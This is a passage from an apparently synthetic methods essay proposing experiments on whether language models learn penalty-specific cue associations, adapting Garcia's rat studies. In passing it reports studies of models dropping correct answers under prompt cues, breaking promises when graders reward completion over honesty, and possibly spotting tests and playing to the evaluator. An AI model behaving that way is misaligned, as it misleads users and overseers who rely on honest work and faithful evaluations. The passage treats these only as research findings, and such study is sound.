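| Both cues | Submit | −1, "Automatic tests: failed" | −1, "Reader's verdict: disliked" |
| Neither cue | Submit | +1, "Accepted" | +1, "Accepted" |
| Either kind | Rewrite | 0, no message | 0, no message |

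A score of −1 has the same effect whoever gives it, so the model must also learn from the message. The simplest way is to train it to predict the message, as Song and colleagues did with written criticism. Another pair of twins should learn from the score alone. If they train on the same programs, answers and numbers in the same order, they should finish with the same weights, and any difference between them would mean the experiment has a fault.

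The training doesn't need much compute. Schulz trained only 37.7 million of a model's 0.6 billion weights, using 64 updates of eight plays each. Here, each update could use four programs with both cues and four with neither.

After training, the experimenter gives the model new programs that contain only cue A, only cue B or neither. To avoid sampling error, the experimenter takes the probability of "submit" directly from the model's output, as Schulz did with the answers in the button game. The learned avoidance, *D*, is the drop in that probability from before training to after. If the probability for programs with cue A falls from 95% before training with P to 15% afterwards, *D*_AP is 0.8. The programs with neither cue show whether the model has begun to rewrite every program, with or without a cue.

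### The interaction contrast

Each twin supplies two scores, so a pair supplies all four cells of Garcia and Koelling's table. The *interaction contrast* combines them:

*I* = (*D*_AP − *D*_BP) − (*D*_AQ − *D*_BQ)

The first bracket is A's advantage over B under penalty P, and the second is its advantage under Q. If A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.2 under both penalties, *I* is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, because A's advantage is large but the same under both. If the scores are 0.8 and 0.2 under P but 0.3 and 0.7 under Q, *I* is 0.6 − (−0.4) = 1.0.

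Different patterns of scores can produce the same *I*. Scores of 1.0 and 0 under P, with 0.5 and 0.5 under Q, also give a contrast of 1.0, although B never scores higher than A. The experimenter should therefore report both brackets as well as *I*.

### Why the order of the cues must reverse

The question is about the strength of an association, but *D* measures behaviour, which need not increase in proportion to that strength. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate the difficulty with a drive of 100 kilometres. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h and from 60 to 70 km/h are equal changes in speed, but the first saves 30 minutes and the second about 14. The effect of speeding up therefore depends on the starting speed when it is measured in minutes, but not when it is measured in kilometres per hour.

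Probabilities in a language model raise the same problem. When a model chooses between two words, the difference between their internal scores equals the *log-odds*, log[*p*/(1 − *p*)], where *p* is the probability of one of the words. If the model almost never answered "rewrite" before training, its probability of doing so afterwards is roughly *D*.

| Cue and penalty | Probability of "rewrite" | Log-odds |
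|---|---|---|
| A, after P | 95.3% | 3 |
| B, after P | 73.1% | 1 |
| A, after Q | 73.1% | 1 |
| B, after Q | 26.9% | −1 |

A's advantage in probability is 22 percentage points under P and 46 under Q, so *I* is −0.24. In log-odds, the advantage is 2 under both, so *I* is zero. The interaction appears in probabilities because a probability of 95% has little room to rise. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, list bounded scales and yes-or-no outcomes among the situations where interactions can appear or disappear in this way.

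Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, showed that only crossover interactions are safe to interpret when the experimenter knows only that the measured score rises with the underlying quantity. In the example with a contrast of 1.0, A scores higher than B under P (0.8 to 0.2) and lower under Q (0.3 to 0.7). For any increasing function *g*, *g*(0.8) is greater than *g*(0.2) and *g*(0.3) is less than *g*(0.7), so the contrast stays positive.

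A crossing in the other direction also counts under Loftus's rule. Suppose cue A scores 0.9 under penalty P and 0.6 under Q, while cue B scores 0.2 under P and 0.5 under Q. A scores higher than B under both penalties, but P is more effective for A and Q is more effective for B. No change of scale removes this pattern either, so it would be good evidence that some cue-penalty pairs are easier to learn than others. The evidence from Domjan's rat pups had this form because it used a different measure for each cue. But the pattern would not fully match the adult rats' result, because the same cue would be best for both penalties.

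A tie under one penalty is weaker evidence than a reversal. Wagenmakers and colleagues class such patterns as borderline, since failing to find a difference does not show there is none, especially when scores are near the top or bottom of the scale. A convincing result needs A clearly ahead under P and B clearly ahead under Q. This is stricter than common practice in psychology. Of 66 significant two-by-two interactions in the 2008 volume of the journal *Psychology and Aging*, Wagenmakers and colleagues judged that only four would survive any change of scale. *The monotonic linear model* offers a statistical test of whether an interaction could vanish under such a change.

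*D* has its own scale problem because it is a subtraction. A fall from 99% to 89% and a fall from 60% to 50% both give 0.10, but the first is about six times as large in log-odds. The experimenter can avoid this by choosing programs for which the model is equally likely to answer "submit" to either cue before training. The final probabilities then determine the order of the *D* scores on any scale.

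### Translating the rat controls

A network can become more sensitive to a cue without any pairing, as a sick rat can. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a pretrained model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples made it give up correct answers when a prompt contained certain cues, though none of the examples contained those cues. The same texts did not have this effect when the researchers wrote them without chat roles, so format matters as well as content.

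Højmark and colleagues had a similar problem. On the early version of o3, both sets of invented documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, including the set in which the grader rewarded finishing the task at the expense of honesty. They suspect that both sets made honesty more prominent. If they had trained only one copy of the model, they might have mistaken this shared effect for a response to the grader's preference.

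Control copies can solve this problem. They read the same programs and messages but receive penalties at random, regardless of the cues. If these copies also avoid A more after P and B more after Q, the messages alone have changed how they react to the cues. Penalizing only the programs without cues would be a worse control, because the copies would learn to treat the cues as signs of safety.

Miller and Domjan also gave every conditioned rat both punishments. In the network version, one twin would get P after programs with the cues and Q in an unrelated task, such as sorting recipes, and the other would get the reverse. Both twins would get each message equally often. The experimenter should mix the two tasks within every update, because training on one task after the other could partly overwrite what the model learned first.

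Another of their controls, a single pairing, becomes a single update. It prevents an early penalty from changing which cue the model responds to at the next one. It also allows a simple calculation. Let *f*(*c*) be the log-odds of "rewrite" for a program with only cue *c*, and let ∇*f*(*c*) be the direction of weight change that raises it fastest. The update has one part, *r*, from the score and another, *m*_P or *m*_Q, from predicting the message. For a small step with learning rate η, the avoidance of cue *c* after penalty P, measured in log-odds, is approximately

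*D*_*c*P ≈ η (*r* + *m*_P) · ∇*f*(*c*)

The score part is the same for both penalties, so it cancels when the four terms go into the contrast:

*I* ≈ η (*m*_P − *m*_Q) · (∇*f*(A) − ∇*f*(B))

The contrast therefore depends only on whether learning to predict the two messages affects the two cues differently. An experimenter could calculate it before training the model. A positive contrast would not guarantee a reversal, because *r* might favour one cue strongly enough to keep it ahead under both penalties. The calculation also assumes plain gradient descent. Adam, the optimiser Schulz used, adjusts the step for each weight according to the sizes of its gradients, so the update is no longer the sum of its two parts.

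The rats also showed the crossed result in freezing and gaping. For the model, the experimenter could add a direct choice by showing it a program with A and another with B and asking which to submit. After P it should choose the program with B, and after Q the one with A. The experimenter could also supply the answer "submit" and measure the probability the model assigns to the penalty message, which could reveal a link that the model has learned but does not act on.

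Untrained networks would replace the newborn pups and make a cleaner comparison, because they have no history. According to the kernel argument, such networks should show no reversal if they are very wide and the labels match. A consistent reversal would suggest that the design of the network or the task was responsible, for example because one message had more words than the other. Testing copies saved at intervals during pretraining would show when a preference first appears.

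### Reversing the history

These controls don't show what creates a bias. To find out, an experimenter can change a network's pretraining, much as Dunlap and Stephens changed the history of their flies, and add the second consequence that the fly study lacked.

One network would pretrain on invented text about programs that contain either an unusual library or an unusual form of address. When a program with an unusual library goes wrong, the text reports a failed test 90% of the time and a reader's dislike 10% of the time. For unusual forms of address, the proportions are 10% and 90%. A second network would pretrain on the same text with these proportions swapped. Each library, form of address and message would appear equally often in both texts, so the texts would differ only in how often each library or form of address was paired with each message.

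Neither network's training text would include "velmo" or "captain" before the penalties began. If reliable pairings create a readiness to learn, the first network should tie "velmo" more readily to failed tests and "captain" to a reader's dislike, and the second should do the opposite. A third network, whose text paired every kind of cue with each message half the time, should show no reversal.

A version that needs less compute would change only a late stage of a real model's pretraining, as Wang and colleagues did when they replaced "okay" with "chicken". In either version, only the weights should carry over from the earlier training into the penalty training. Schulz cleared the prompt and reset the optimiser between the two phases. He also rescaled some of the weights without changing the model's outputs, because the scale of the weights can affect how fast a network learns.

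### Many seeds and matched cues

Random starting weights can produce a crossed pattern in a single network by chance, so the experiment needs many networks. Testing one network on thousands of programs does not solve this problem. Schulz counted each pair of twins as one observation, and counted each model as one when comparing several starting models. For the reversed histories, the natural unit is a pair of networks that start with the same random weights and then pretrain on opposite texts.

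Schulz's analysis also needs at least six pairs to reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05. A sign-flip test calculates how often an average at least as large as the observed one would arise if the sign of each observation were random. When all eight pairs point the same way, the two-sided p-value is 2/2⁸, or 0.008. With five pairs, it cannot fall below 2/2⁵, or 0.06, however large the effect. Detecting a modest bias reliably would take many more than six pairs.

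The cues should also be equally available, in Hermann and colleagues' sense of the word. A difference in availability can hide a reversal, though it cannot produce one. If A were so easy to learn that it scored 0.6 under Q while B scored 0.5, A would lead under both penalties even if the network had a real bias towards B when Q follows.

The experimenter could match the cues in advance, as Pounds did for pigeons, by training separate copies of the network on each cue alone and adjusting the cues until the copies learn them equally fast. This training should use scores without messages, because matching the cues with one of the messages present could cancel part of the bias being studied.

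The positions of the two cues also need to be matched. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) compared cues placed before and after the options in a question. The results suggest that how much training reduces a cue's influence depends more on the cue's position than on its phrasing, though the training wordings were varied enough to limit the comparison. The import line and the comment should therefore be adjacent, with their order swapped in half the programs. Repeating the experiment with other libraries and forms of address would show whether the result depends on a particular word.

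### Three sets of predictions

The table shows the expected scores if the model has no bias, if cue A is stronger in general, or if the model ties A more readily to penalty P and B to penalty Q. It assumes the penalties are equally effective. Where a cell has two scores, the first is for A and the second for B.

| Measure | No bias | General cue strength | Pair-specific bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance after P | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.2 |
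| Avoidance after Q | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.7 |
| Contrast *I* | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Program the model submits, given a choice | Either | The one with B, after both penalties | The one with B after P, the one with A after Q |
| Untrained networks | Neither cue leads | A may lead after both penalties | No reversal |
| Pretraining pairings swapped | No change | A still leads after both penalties | B leads after P, A leads after Q |

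If one penalty is more effective than the other, general cue strength can also make the contrast nonzero, so the order of the cues in the top two rows is more informative than *I*. The bottom row is the most demanding test of preparedness because it requires the preference to follow the history.

### Words that give the answer away

The most serious confound in a language model is the meaning of the words. The message "Automatic tests: failed" may direct the model towards the library because failed tests and libraries belong to the same subject, just as the label "fiction" directed GPT-3 towards genre. Measuring the probability the model assigns to each message after each cue, before any training, would reveal an existing association but not a hint that takes effect only when the message appears.

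The copies with random penalties also help separate the effect of a hint from learning the pairing. They receive the same messages, so a hint should affect them too, but learning from the pairing should appear only in copies for which the cues predict the penalty. The comparison is imperfect because a hint might also change how the model interprets the paired examples.

Removing all meaning from the messages, as with the arbitrary labels in Mehri and Schütze's experiment, would solve this problem but could also remove the bias that Garcia's test is meant to detect. A language model learns what a word goes with during pretraining, and any preparedness would come from pretraining too.

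Running the experiment with ordinary messages would show whether an existing model has a crossed preference. To test whether a history of pairings can create one, the experimenter could use nonsense messages, such as "Result: plin" and "Result: zorp", that acquire their associations only from the invented pretraining text. The experimenter then knows where every association came from, and the swapped text uses the same words.

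Tastes and nausea would be a particularly poor choice of cue and penalty for a model pretrained on ordinary text. Descriptions of Garcia's experiment are common in textbooks, so the model could reproduce his result from its training data. Højmark and colleagues had a related concern, and used fine-tuning instead of stating a grader's preference in the prompt partly because a capable model might identify the statement as a test and act on what it infers the evaluator wants.

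### Penalties that fall on different outputs

The other major confound is that real feedback channels penalise different outputs, so a model could learn about different features simply because those features predicted the scores. The scripted outcomes prevent this at the start of training, but if the twins answer freely, their answers will diverge, and so will their penalties.

Schulz's second experiment fixed the answers in advance. The experimenter could do the same here by sampling one set of answers from the starting model and training every copy on that set in the same order. The copies would then differ only in which message followed a penalised answer. This would make the test somewhat less realistic, because a copy would keep learning from answers it had become unlikely to give.

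A second run could let the copies answer freely. If the cues reversed in both runs, differences in the answers could not fully explain the reversal. If the cues reversed only when the copies answered freely, the reversal would more likely come from the evidence each copy had gathered itself.
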